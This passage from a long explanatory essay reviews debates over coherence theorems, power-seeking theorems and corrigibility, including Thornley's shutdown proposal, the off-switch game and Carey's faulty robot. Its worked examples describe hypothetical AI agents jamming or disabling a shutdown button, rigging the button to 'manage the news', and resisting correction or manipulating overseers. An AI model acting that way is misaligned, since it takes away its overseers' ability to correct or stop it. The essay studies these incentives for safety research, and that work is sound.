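Another commenter gave a better example, an agent that cares about apples and bananas but has no rate of exchange between them. It prefers one basket to another only if the first has at least as many of each fruit and more of one. Suppose it has 3 apples and 2 bananas, and accepts a swap for 2 apples and 4 bananas. Someone then offers it 3 apples and 1 banana. It has no preference between that basket and the one it holds, but it declines because the new basket has one less banana than the one it started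 with and no more apples. This agent wastes no fruit, even though no utility function matches its preferences.

### Whose definition?

Several people objected to the definition instead. One commenter preferred Yudkowsky's own, looser account, on which a coherence theorem has the form: if you are not shooting yourself in the foot in sense X, then we can view you as having coherence property Y. On that account there are plenty of coherence theorems. Another compared Thornley's title to announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem do not always hold. (Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of ranking candidates by votes can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once.)

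Thornley said that he was following common usage, and that his second sentence explained how he used the term. He also gave an argument that does not depend on the term. Whatever X and Y are, either no such theorem exists, or one exists but is too weak to show that advanced agents will maximize expected utility.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the objection more carefully, using a small theorem of his own. Suppose that no round trip through several worlds ever costs an agent money overall. Then if the agent would pay to move from world v to world w, and from w to x, it would not pay to move from x back to v. The proof takes one line, since otherwise the round trip v → w → x → v would cost it money.

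Shah pointed out that his theorem assumes Completeness without mentioning it. P assigns an amount to *every* pair of worlds, so the agent can compare any two. He introduced the assumption through his notation, before stating any axioms, much as Hansson's philosophers removed a meaning of "permitted" before they used any symbols. Every English summary of a theorem leaves out some of its conditions, so Shah thought it unfair to accuse people of error for that alone. A critic should complain only if the summary omits a condition that readers might reject.

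Completeness is such a condition, at least in this argument. Arrow's conditions are the part of his theorem that people discuss, but many of the passages Thornley quotes in his appendix go straight from avoiding waste to having a utility function without mentioning Completeness. Shah and Thornley eventually agreed on what the theorems establish, and disagreed mainly about whether other people had made a serious mistake.

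### The charge that the version was weak

A later reviewer on LessWrong wrote that Thornley's whole framing attacks a weak man, a real but inferior version of the argument. The reviewer thought "coherence theories" matter more than any individual theorem. On this view, the case for expected utility rests on the theory built around it, so doubts about one axiom do little to weaken that case.

John Wentworth had made a similar case before Thornley wrote. In a review of Yudkowsky's main essay on the subject, he complained that the most common mistake in these debates came from people who had heard only of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and thought they knew what the argument was about. The essay does not mention that theorem. Wentworth considered the complete class theorem and Savage's theorem more important, partly because they derive an agent's probabilities from its choices instead of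 assuming them. He thought the real justification for expected utility was that many different theorems, along with some empirical results, support similar conclusions.

The complaint about knowing only one theorem does not apply to Thornley, who discusses all the ones Wentworth names. Wentworth also saw large problems with the known theorems. In an idealized financial market, no sure profit goes untaken, but economists have proved that such a market is not in general equivalent to a single expected utility maximizer. The apples-and-bananas agent roughly shows how this can happen. It ranks baskets like a partnership between someone who wants apples and someone who wants bananas, preferring one basket to another only if at least one partner gains and neither loses. Wentworth guessed that the "real" coherence theorem was still undiscovered, and that it would probably describe an efficient system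 as a market of many maximizers.

Thornley agreed with most of what the LessWrong reviewer presented as the real argument, but answered that, "weak man or not", the version he refuted had long been prominent on LessWrong, and that it matters whether it is true. His appendix supports the claim about prominence with passages by several writers, going back to a 2007 paper in which Steve Omohundro claimed to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from a lack of "vulnerabilities" alone. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked Completeness.

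### Does maximizing expected utility imply anything?

Some years earlier, Shah had objected to a later step in the argument. His objection, as Grace explains in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), starts from the fact that *any* behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that lies on the ground and twitches perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to whatever it actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else, where the situation includes the whole history of the world. Similarly, a passenger who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not necessarily been money-pumped, because she may have wanted a holiday. So knowing that an AI maximizes expected utility doesn't help us predict whether it will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, and we can't conclude from it that the AI is dangerous, since the same description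 fits the twitching robot.

This is compatible with Thornley's claim that some agents cannot be represented as maximizers at all, because Shah and Thornley are talking about different objects of preference. Shah lets the utility function score entire histories, so an agent may have wanted a seemingly wasteful swap for its own sake. Thornley keeps the options fixed as eggs and albums, and then some patterns of choice fit no function. Anyone who uses a coherence argument has to choose between these approaches. If the function may score whole histories, its existence is trivial. If it may score only eggs, albums or money, its existence is informative, but the arguer has to explain why the agent cares about those things in that way.

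Wentworth replied to Shah that the theorems become informative once an agent has limited resources that it wants more of, and that limited resources are everywhere, even for a bacterium in search of food. Shah agreed, but said that people often presented the argument as if it followed from mathematics alone. He thinks that a case for AI risk needs separate reasons to expect goal-directed AI, and that there are plausible ones.

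Grace defends a softer version. She objects that Shah asks what coherence logically implies, when the question should be whether it makes some behaviours more probable. She also thinks an agent can be incoherent inside even if an observer could find preferences that fit everything it does. Her example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for extra morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for no more than it could have had for $5. The program might like that exact sequence of purchases, but if it is acting on a preference for better memberships and for keeping money, and weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next, then both it and its makers have a reason to reform it.

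Grace calls this a *force* towards coherence. She guesses that it is usually also a force towards goal-directed behaviour, because an agent that stops working against itself moves the world further in one direction. A company that changes its chief executive and its whole strategy every few weeks gets less done than one that sticks to a strategy. She does not claim that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the force is, and humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

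Thornley's later analysis partly weakens this argument. Grace imagines a creature that doesn't care whether it trades between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one, and she expects reform to leave it valuing a red ball at exactly twelve. In Thornley's terms, the creature has a preferential gap. It could swap fifteen blue balls for a red one and then the red one for ten blue, wasting five, but the policy of remembering what it turned down prevents this without fixing an exchange rate. Avoiding waste is still a reason for an agent to get rid of cycles and inconsistent weights, but it is a much weaker reason to close gaps.

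### Does the reconstruction capture the argument?

Thornley's version matches the informal one on clear cases. Both count the pizza buyer as wasteful. Both also falsely imply that the apples-and-bananas agent must be wasting something, so that example counts equally against both.

Whether premise 1 plays the same role as its informal counterpart depends on whose argument it is. Many of the passages Thornley quotes rely on the theorems alone to get from "wastes nothing" to "has a utility function", and his verdict on those passages stands. Wentworth and the LessWrong reviewer treat the theorems as evidence, and Grace takes them to point to an incentive, so refuting premise 1 weakens their arguments but does not refute them. Yudkowsky wrote that behaviour which fits no expected utility ought to correspond to some dominated strategy, but he also described the theorems as "multiple spotlights"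 on one mathematical structure. His older texts therefore support both Thornley's reading and the looser one, if he now prefers it.

Thornley acknowledges that his definition of a coherence theorem departs from looser usage, but his verdict on the argument does not depend on it. Under the looser definition, his title would be false, but the step to utility maximization would still need Completeness. A more important departure is that the informal idea was that capable agents will *behave like* maximizers, while Thornley asks whether they can be represented exactly as maximizers. A commenter argued that an agent with one gap in its preferences differs only trivially from a maximizer. Thornley agreed for a single gap, but replied that agents can have any number of gaps, which could make them behave very differently.

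Thornley made a larger concession in the same discussion. He said the commenter could well be right that if people build or evolve the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it well, they will probably get something close to an expected utility maximizer. He mainly wanted to deny that an agent built with gaps would be forced to close them later. This claim is narrower than his title suggests, but a developer could use it.

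### Agents with no preference about shutdown

Thornley's interest in gaps in preferences comes from the problem of building an AI that lets people turn it off. He thinks MIRI failed to find a formula for such an agent in its 2015 paper on corrigibility because it considered only agents with complete preferences.

He argues that a useful agent must prefer some results to others, say A+ to A. Let S be shutdown, and suppose that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. If it is indifferent between S and A, it must prefer A+ to S, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown when A+ is on offer. If it is indifferent between S and A+, it must prefer S to A, so it has a reason to bring shutdown about when A is the alternative. It therefore cannot be indifferent between S and both results, but an agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between S and either one, just as the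 woman with the egg can lack a preference between her album and either version of the egg.

He therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long before shutdown. Such an agent would not pay any cost to change how probable an early or a late shutdown is. An invented example shows how this works. An AI runs a factory, and there is a 50 percent chance that its operators will shut it down at noon. It makes 10 units of output by noon, or 100 if it runs until evening. It could jam the shutdown button, which would cost it one unit in either case and cut the chance of a noon shutdown to 1 percent. A maximizer of expected output compares

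0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 with 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × 99 ≈ 98,

and jams the button. Thornley's agent compares short days with short days and long days with long days. Jamming the button gives it 9 units instead of 10 on a short day and 99 instead of 100 on a long one. It gains nothing in exchange, because it does not prefer long days to short ones. It leaves the button alone and still tries to make as much as possible in whatever time it has.

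The rule covers only interference that costs the agent something. If jamming the button were free, nothing in these preferences would count against it.

One critic doubted that the gaps in an agent's preferences would last. An agent that remembers what it has turned down settles more comparisons with each choice, so after enough choices its behavior might look as if its preferences were complete. Thornley's counterexample is an agent that swaps A for B, swaps back, and then refuses to trade A for a slightly improved B. The policy allows all three choices. An agent with complete preferences that was willing to swap both ways must be indifferent between A and B, so it would take the improved B.

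The reviewer who made the weak-man charge also wrote that coherence arguments in a broad sense are a reason to be sceptical of the proposal, but that people should examine the proposal directly instead of arguing about theorems. A commenter had earlier asked Thornley for a realistic case of a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences, and he had answered that he was working on it. An agent like the one in the factory would be such a case if someone could train it.

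That is a practical question, and Thornley is optimistic because the rule is simple. He argues that agents would find it hard to learn not to manipulate shutdown, because what counts as manipulation depends on complicated human preferences. His own rule, that an agent should not give anything up to change when it is shut down, does not refer to human preferences. He wants to train agents on as wide a range of shutdown-related choices as possible, so that few situations after release will be new to them, and said that he and some collaborators were testing the idea in a simple setting. He also thinks an agent is unlikely to pretend to follow the rule during training, because it would need long-term goals to do so and probably won't have them before reinforcement learning begins. He concedes that his method still depends to some extent on agents applying the rule in situations unlike any they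 met in training.

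## Power-seeking theorems: a result its author came to qualify

Thornley's rule would be unnecessary if most agents had no reason to avoid shutdown. Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, tried to prove that most goals give an agent such a reason. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved that in certain environments, keeping options open is the best way to achieve most goals. They revised the paper several times, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, published it in 2021. Turner has since said that the paper's setting is misleading for thinking about AI alignment.

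### What the theorems establish

The paper's model is a *Markov decision process*, which is a set of states and the actions that move an agent between them. A *reward function* assigns each state a number. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy yields as much total reward as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less.

Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he escapes with a cherry, or he escapes with an apple. There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Two of them put the 10 on death and four put it on a fruit, so most favour survival.

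The theorems generalize this count to cases where the options that follow one action contain a copy of the options that follow another, meaning that swapping the labels of states in pairs would match them up. In these cases, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the action with more options as favour the other. This improves on the k/(k + 1) calculation, which assumed that every score came from the same distribution. But the result gives every rearrangement equal weight, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some may be likelier than others in practice.

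They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the agent cares more about the future. V\* is the most reward a policy can collect starting from s, and E averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state with no way out has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3.

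Seeking power in this sense is not always optimal. In one of the paper's examples, an action leading to a state with power 3/4 is the best choice for only a third of goals. For the rest, an action leading to a state with power 2/3 is better, because going through the more powerful state would be a detour.

Turner and colleagues caution that "Our results do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power." They note that most real tasks hide some information from the agent, and that learned policies are rarely optimal. Yet they expected their main conclusions to generalize, since researchers are always trying to make learned policies closer to optimal. They also conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The caution accurately describes what they had proved, but the expectation and the conjecture are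 bridging claims.

### A complaint about how people would read it

While Turner was still revising the paper, a critic in an online discussion advised people not to cite it as formally proving a core argument about AI alignment. The critic thought the title could give that impression, and that a prominent sceptic had already taken an early version as a formalization of instrumental convergence. Turner denied claiming any such proof. He agreed with the advice but thought the paper no longer needed it, because he had already hedged more carefully than most authors do and did not want to hedge further.

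The critic had a stronger case on a narrower point, that readers could not easily tell which environments the theorems covered. One counterexample was a one-way street with five places where a car can stop, with the last representing shutdown. If all that matters is where the car ends up, and each place is equally likely to be the best, then four goals out of five favour driving on from the first place. But driving on gives up an option, so most goals favour *losing* power. Turner replied that his conditions exclude this choice, because a car that waits can still reach every place further on. He added that under four goals out of five, the car would still stop before the last place.

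The critic also imagined a Pac-Man game in which the ghosts move at random. A dead Pac-Man is certain to stay on one final screen, but no strategy guarantees that a living one will reach any particular screen. The outcomes available to a living Pac-Man therefore include no exact copy of the outcome of dying, and the critic argued that the theorems no longer apply, even though a living Pac-Man still has more options. The paper acknowledges that irregular randomness can make its conditions hard to meet, and Turner agreed that it needed to explain those conditions better.

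### What Turner said later

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to adjust a neural network so that behaviour which led to high reward becomes more likely. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that the network does not necessarily come to pursue reward as a result. The game-playing AI that learned to go right instead of collecting the coin is an example, since an optimal policy for its reward function would have gone to the coin wherever it was.

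On this view, the bridging claim that fails is that results about optimal policies carry over to the policies that training produces. The theorems concern behaviour that would maximize a reward function. If a trained system is not trying to maximize its reward, we may learn little from them about what it will do. Better training does not necessarily help, because a policy can be nearly optimal on its training tasks and still pursue something else in a new situation.

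When Turner announced a sequel in February 2023, he wrote that the first paper "super strongly" makes the mistake of treating reward as the target. He said the sequel, unlike the first paper, had a chance of applying to realistic agents. He has since added disclaimers to the first paper and thinks they make it "at least passable" in this respect.

In 2022, looking back on his doctorate, Turner had also said he wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner, because he did not think the work was useful enough. He could not imagine anyone saying, in hindsight, that alignment would have gone unsolved without it. Another researcher disagreed, partly because the paper was good for persuading people, which is roughly the use the earlier critic had worried about. This researcher had often sent colleagues at DeepMind to it, since a formal conference paper was a better reference for them than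 Omohundro's informal one.

Turner does not withdraw any theorem in these statements. In the note about the disclaimers, he says that he still likes the first paper, is proud of it, and thinks it was well written within its scope. He also approved of its gloomier tone, though by September 2024 he said he felt less gloomy about the technical problem of alignment. He rejects using results about optimal policies as a guide to trained systems. The original paper partly supports this reading, because its introduction leaves the step to learned policies for future work. He also says he has changed his mind about how promising that step was.

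### What the sequel repairs

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli drop the requirement that the agent be optimal. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. A procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if some rearrangement turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second. If n rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings favour the second set as the first. In the Pac-Man case n is 2, because one can swap the reward for death with the reward for either fruit.

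Many imperfect procedures meet this condition, but one that always makes the same choice does not. The paper applies the idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores rooms and collects items. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room under any of the reward functions considered. A better explorer can be redirected by changing the rewards. For example, if the first room contains a key and a sword lies further on, the agent stays when the key is worth more and leaves when the two rewards are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that better algorithms tend to be more retargetable, and so more inclined to seek power under most settings.

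This removes the dependence on optimal policies, but the link between reward and goals is still missing. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different reward functions would train different internal goals into an agent, but they label this speculation. They also say their results are not a concern if the AI is aligned with human interests.

The exception for aligned AI matters because developers do not choose settings at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 999 out of 1,000 settings would make a system resist shutdown. A random choice would produce a system that resists 99.9 percent of the time, but developers who can find the harmless setting nine times out of ten would get such a system only 10 percent of the time, even if there were a million bad settings. Retargetability also allows a developer to aim a system at something harmless.

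### Thorstad's five challenges

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help an agent achieve many different goals. The second is that many agents will therefore pursue power. The third, which the case for ruin depends on, is that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He uses himself as an example to show that the first claim does not imply the others. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

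His first challenge, *premise shifting*, is that the theorems establish a different claim, that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown. An agent gains power in the paper's sense whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales. Turner and colleagues had themselves written that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower others.

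The *wise fool problem* is that the agents in these arguments are clever enough to defeat humanity, yet the models represent them with simple tools from reinforcement learning. Thorstad notes that psychologists consider such tools inadequate even for describing people.

A defender can answer that an optimal policy is only a pattern of behaviour, and that the theorems do not limit the thinking behind it. But the theorems do restrict the agent's values, because each state must have a fixed reward.

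*Designer neutrality* means assuming almost nothing about the people who build the system. Turner and colleagues partly concede this point, writing that designers usually try to specify a good reward function but that doing so may be hard. Thorstad replies that they need an argument for this difficulty, which the theorems do not provide.

The challenge of *threat durability* is whether the threat has an easy fix. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. So either developers can make AI safe by adding Dreamland, or a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, but that would make the number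 of states a poor guide to what an agent will want. Belrose and Pope object similarly to the principle of indifference, because its result depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

The last challenge, *amorality*, is that the theorems leave out moral understanding and motivation. Thorstad (2026) gives an example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Three quarters of the rearrangements of those numbers make a crime the best option, but this does not make him likely to commit one. The rearrangements matter only if he could easily have ended up with those values. He thinks the same is true of an AI that learns well from reasonably good training.

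His evidence about AI is weaker. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence of moral understanding, which MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to have, but it is much weaker evidence about what would motivate a more capable system.

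### What other formal work supports

Some formal arguments do not count reward functions. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published one in 2015 that is closer to the story of the paperclip machine. Their agent divides the universe into regions, scores each one, and tries to maximize the total. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it will strip that region of resources whenever this lets it gain more elsewhere. If the region's state can change the region's score by at most c, the agent will still strip it when the gain elsewhere is greater than c.

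Thorstad finds the first result plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to his grinding up coffee beans, which he cares little about, every morning. He objects that the model takes as given how much the agent cares about the human region, so the agent's designers might simply make it care a lot. Yudkowsky would answer that nobody knows how to do this reliably, but that is a claim about training, which the theorem does not address.

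The philosopher Dmitri Gallow studied what follows from assuming very little about an agent's desires. According to Thorstad, he found only a few tendencies: keeping options open, preserving one's current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. This supports part of the informal claim, including that an agent would have some reason to avoid shutdown. But Gallow argues that disempowering humans might not keep options open, for example because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

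Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. He warns that the claim may not predict much, because one can't always say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goal. Whether a fortune is more useful than a seat in parliament, for example, can depend on that goal. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which are the agents the argument for ruin is about.

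### The proof and the argument

The limits Turner found count mainly against the proof. Long before his theorems, Omohundro and Bostrom argued that power is useful for most goals because an agent can do more if it has resources and keeps running. That argument does not depend on counting rearrangements or on training that produces optimal policies. People can no longer cite the theorems as rigorous support for it, but the argument itself is no weaker than before.

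Turner's view of reward affects the informal argument but does not clearly favour either side. If reward does not determine what a system pursues, critics can dismiss predictions that start from a badly chosen reward function. But developers also can't assume that a well-chosen one will produce a system with good goals.

Thorstad's distinction between wanting some power and taking all of it is a bigger problem for the informal argument, which also has to get from one to the other. Bensinger does this with a separate premise, that advanced systems will by default not value human survival as an end. If Bensinger is right, Thorstad's comparison with the bank robbery fails, because only the other things Thorstad values keep him from robbing the bank. None of these theorems establishes whether training will give AI systems values of that kind.

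## Corrigibility: a model that keeps part of the idea

If developers can't be sure of giving an AI good values at the first attempt, they will want one that lets them fix its values afterwards. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked whether anyone could build such a system. Yudkowsky was a co-author. In paraphrase, a corrigible system must at least:

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
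2. not manipulate or deceive them;
3. tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the fault;
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

The second demand matters because a system can avoid correction without touching its off switch. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible AI to an employee crafty enough to keep his company from firing him, perhaps through legal technicalities or manipulation.

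Soares and colleagues also cared about why a system accepts correction. Ideally, they thought, it would understand that it may be flawed. They did not want a system that would like to resist its creators but can't, because a smarter system might find a way round any restraint. They compared such restraints to fixing a toaster that burns bread by building in a cooler to counteract the heat. They admitted that nobody was close to formalizing their ideal system.

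### An agent that doesn't mind the button

"Corrigibility" simplifies the problem to a single shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. One utility function scores its ordinary work, and another rewards it for shutting down after a press. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent expects to score 100 by working and 20 by shutting down. Then it has a reason to keep the programmers away from the button. If shutting down scores 200 instead, it has a reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

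The natural repair is a correction that makes the two scores equal, so that an agent expecting 100 from its work also gets 100 for shutting down. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent will give up none of its score to make a press more or less likely. But they found that it would still be incorrigible in two ways. It won't sacrifice even a little of its work to make sure that the machines it builds also obey the button. It also has a reason to "manage the news". Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that it expects 5. It can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the correction sets the score for shutting down to 10, and the agent expects 10 however the coin lands.

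Soares and colleagues called this a toy model and thought the eventual theory of corrigibility would probably look nothing like it. People at MIRI have since said they somewhat regret framing the problem as a choice between working and shutting down. They had wanted to understand an AI that keeps learning its preferences from people. Such an AI must not remove the mechanism for learning them, manipulate people into giving easy answers, or work out where the learning would end and then ignore anyone who says it has gone wrong.

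### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), from a Berkeley group that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, took a different approach. It analysed a game in which a robot wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

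Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows her own preferences will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, which yields 0.7 × 10 = 7. Waiting therefore gains 6 over the next best option. In general, if U is the value of the action, the gain from waiting is

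Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) },

which here is the smaller of 7 and 6. The first number is the advantage of waiting over switching off, and the second is its advantage over acting at once.

The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If the probability that the action is good rises to 0.99, acting yields 9.7 and waiting 9.9, a gain of only 0.2, and at certainty the gain is zero. Waiting can be worse than acting only if the human makes mistakes. The last column below shows the results if she makes the wrong choice one time in ten.

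| Probability that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Wait, infallible human | Wait, fallible human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 0 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.89 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

With this fallible human, the robot bypasses the switch once it is more than about 95 percent sure that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people err mostly when little is at stake, but their robot also bypasses the switch once it is sure enough. They think this is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let him switch it off.

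The robot waits only because the human's choice carries information. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would yield 0.5 and the robot would do better to act. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

### Fully updated deference

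Yudkowsky's circle raises an objection it calls the "problem of fully updated deference", which *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes as MIRI's answer to Russell's group. The robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't, but it could also learn this in other ways, such as by watching her. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer.

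In the example above, this can matter before the robot has learned anything. Suppose the robot can disable its switch, find out whether the action is good without losing any utility, and then act only if it is. This yields 7, the same as waiting for an infallible human and more than the 5.7 it gets by waiting for the fallible one. A robot that foresees this has a reason to disable the switch now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their conclusion, where they describe the human's press being the only source of information as an important limitation of the model.

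Making human behaviour uninformative to the robot could keep it uncertain, but the press would then be uninformative too, and the robot would have no reason to wait for it. A robot stuck at 70 percent that expects to learn nothing more will compare 1 with 0 and act.

None of this is obviously harmful if the robot ends up with the right beliefs about what people want. In the example, it does only what the human would have approved, and more reliably than if it had relied on her to decide. MIRI's side accepts that a robot sure to end up with the right beliefs would solve most of the problem, but worries that the robot will learn as much as it can and still be wrong. In the 2022 post's comic version, an AI built to satisfy human preferences plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is uncertain which colour that is, but not whether people want the paperclips.

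Soares and colleagues had raised the same difficulty in 2015, before the off-switch game. They imagined an AI told to maximize people's internal satisfaction. Its programmers expect to correct it by saying they are dissatisfied. The AI would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### Carey's robot with a sign error

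Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, turned this worry into a series of small games. MIRI supported the research. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the Berkeley group's general model of a robot that learns a person's goals while helping her. Carey's robot has a roughly accurate idea of how rational the human is, but it may have the wrong formula for connecting her preferences to rewards.

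In his first game, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a programming error that turns the minus sign into a plus, so it believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but it prefers the risky action in either case, so nothing the human tells it about θ will change its choice. The −50 outcome happens 5 percent of the time, which lowers the expected payoff by 2.5, more than the human can gain on average from all the other cases.

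Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to use it. Carey then gave the robot a hard-wired rule to obey shutdown orders. The human can now ask for the safe action and then order a shutdown, which yields 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if some route gives the human no chance to order the shutdown, the faulty robot takes it. A large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down too. Compensating the robot for what it loses by shutting down works if avoiding the button leaves the robot worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit.

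### What the game's authors can say

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote before Carey, but part of their paper serves as a reply. They tell designers to represent the real uncertainty about what people want, since an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. On this view, lasting uncertainty is a design requirement, which Carey's faulty robot fails to meet because it assigns zero probability to the truth. A little doubt would have been enough. Suppose the robot had allowed a 5 percent chance that the risky action was worth −50 and otherwise expected 54, and the human gives the wrong order 1 percent of the time. An order to shut down would raise the probability of the bad outcome from 5 percent to about 84 percent. The robot would then expect to lose about 33 by carrying on, so it would shut down.

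Carey answers that this requires a robot that is uncertain about everything that could matter. No computer can reason about all possible worlds and values, so programmers will use approximations, which may have bugs. He points out that people want a shutdown button for the case where everything else has failed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss in usefulness is greater when it has more options.

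They can also reply that the game was meant to isolate one incentive. They compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple model of many complicated situations, and leave repeated interactions and errors in the robot's model to future work. Carey wanted a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL.

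### Which part of the idea the game keeps

Under both the game and the informal idea, a robot clearly fails if it is certain of its objective and disables the switch because the human might press it wrongly. Carey's faulty robot fails only under the informal idea. Anyone who wants a shutdown button wants it to work on that robot, but given what the robot believes, it is acting exactly as it should by the game's reasoning.

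The reason for deferring is also different. In the game, the robot defers because it learns about human preferences in a way that makes it treat the press as good evidence. Soares and colleagues wanted a robot that would defer even if its way of learning were mistaken.

The test of departures gives a mixed result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues declare most of their departures, including the single round of play and the single source of information. But giving the robot another source of information can reverse their result, as the case of the fallible human showed. They also describe corrigible agents simply as ones that let people switch them off, which leaves out the demands about manipulation, repairs and successor systems. Harms, a MIRI researcher, objected when someone else's account of corrigibility similarly left out the demand not to manipulate.

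The game therefore models part of the first demand, the incentive to accept being switched off, and its result applies to that part. Soares and colleagues had said that almost all rational agents are motivated to resist changes to their preferences. The game shows that a rational agent can instead welcome the off switch if it is uncertain about its objective and the human's choice is informative enough. This qualifies the original argument. It was not a straw man, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offered an alternative model and did not claim to refute anyone. However, it is misleading to cite the game to show that uncertainty makes AI corrigible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues come close to doing so when they write that CIRL "naturally leads to corrigible incentives".

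### Harms's "faux" formalism

Max Harms proposes building an AI whose only goal is to be corrigible. In *0. CAST*, which introduces the proposal, he asks readers not to assume that his colleagues at MIRI endorse it. In 2024 he tried to write the goal as an equation and called the result "Formal (Faux) Corrigibility".

His measure starts from a person's power, which he defines as how much better the world is, by her own values, when her actions express those values than when they express random ones. He illustrates it with a queen, Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent of the time. If her servants bring what she ordered 70 percent of the time and otherwise pick one of the other two foods, her meal is worth 44.5 on average. If her orders expressed random values, the average would be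 13.3, so her power is about 31. With perfectly obedient servants, her power would be about 57.

Now suppose the servants can read her face and always bring her favourite food, whatever she orders. She eats better than ever, but her power is zero because her orders make no difference. These servants resemble a fully updated robot. The off-switch game does not penalize them, because it scores only how well the human does, but Harms's measure does.

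An AI's corrigibility is then

corrigibility = empowerment × similarity,

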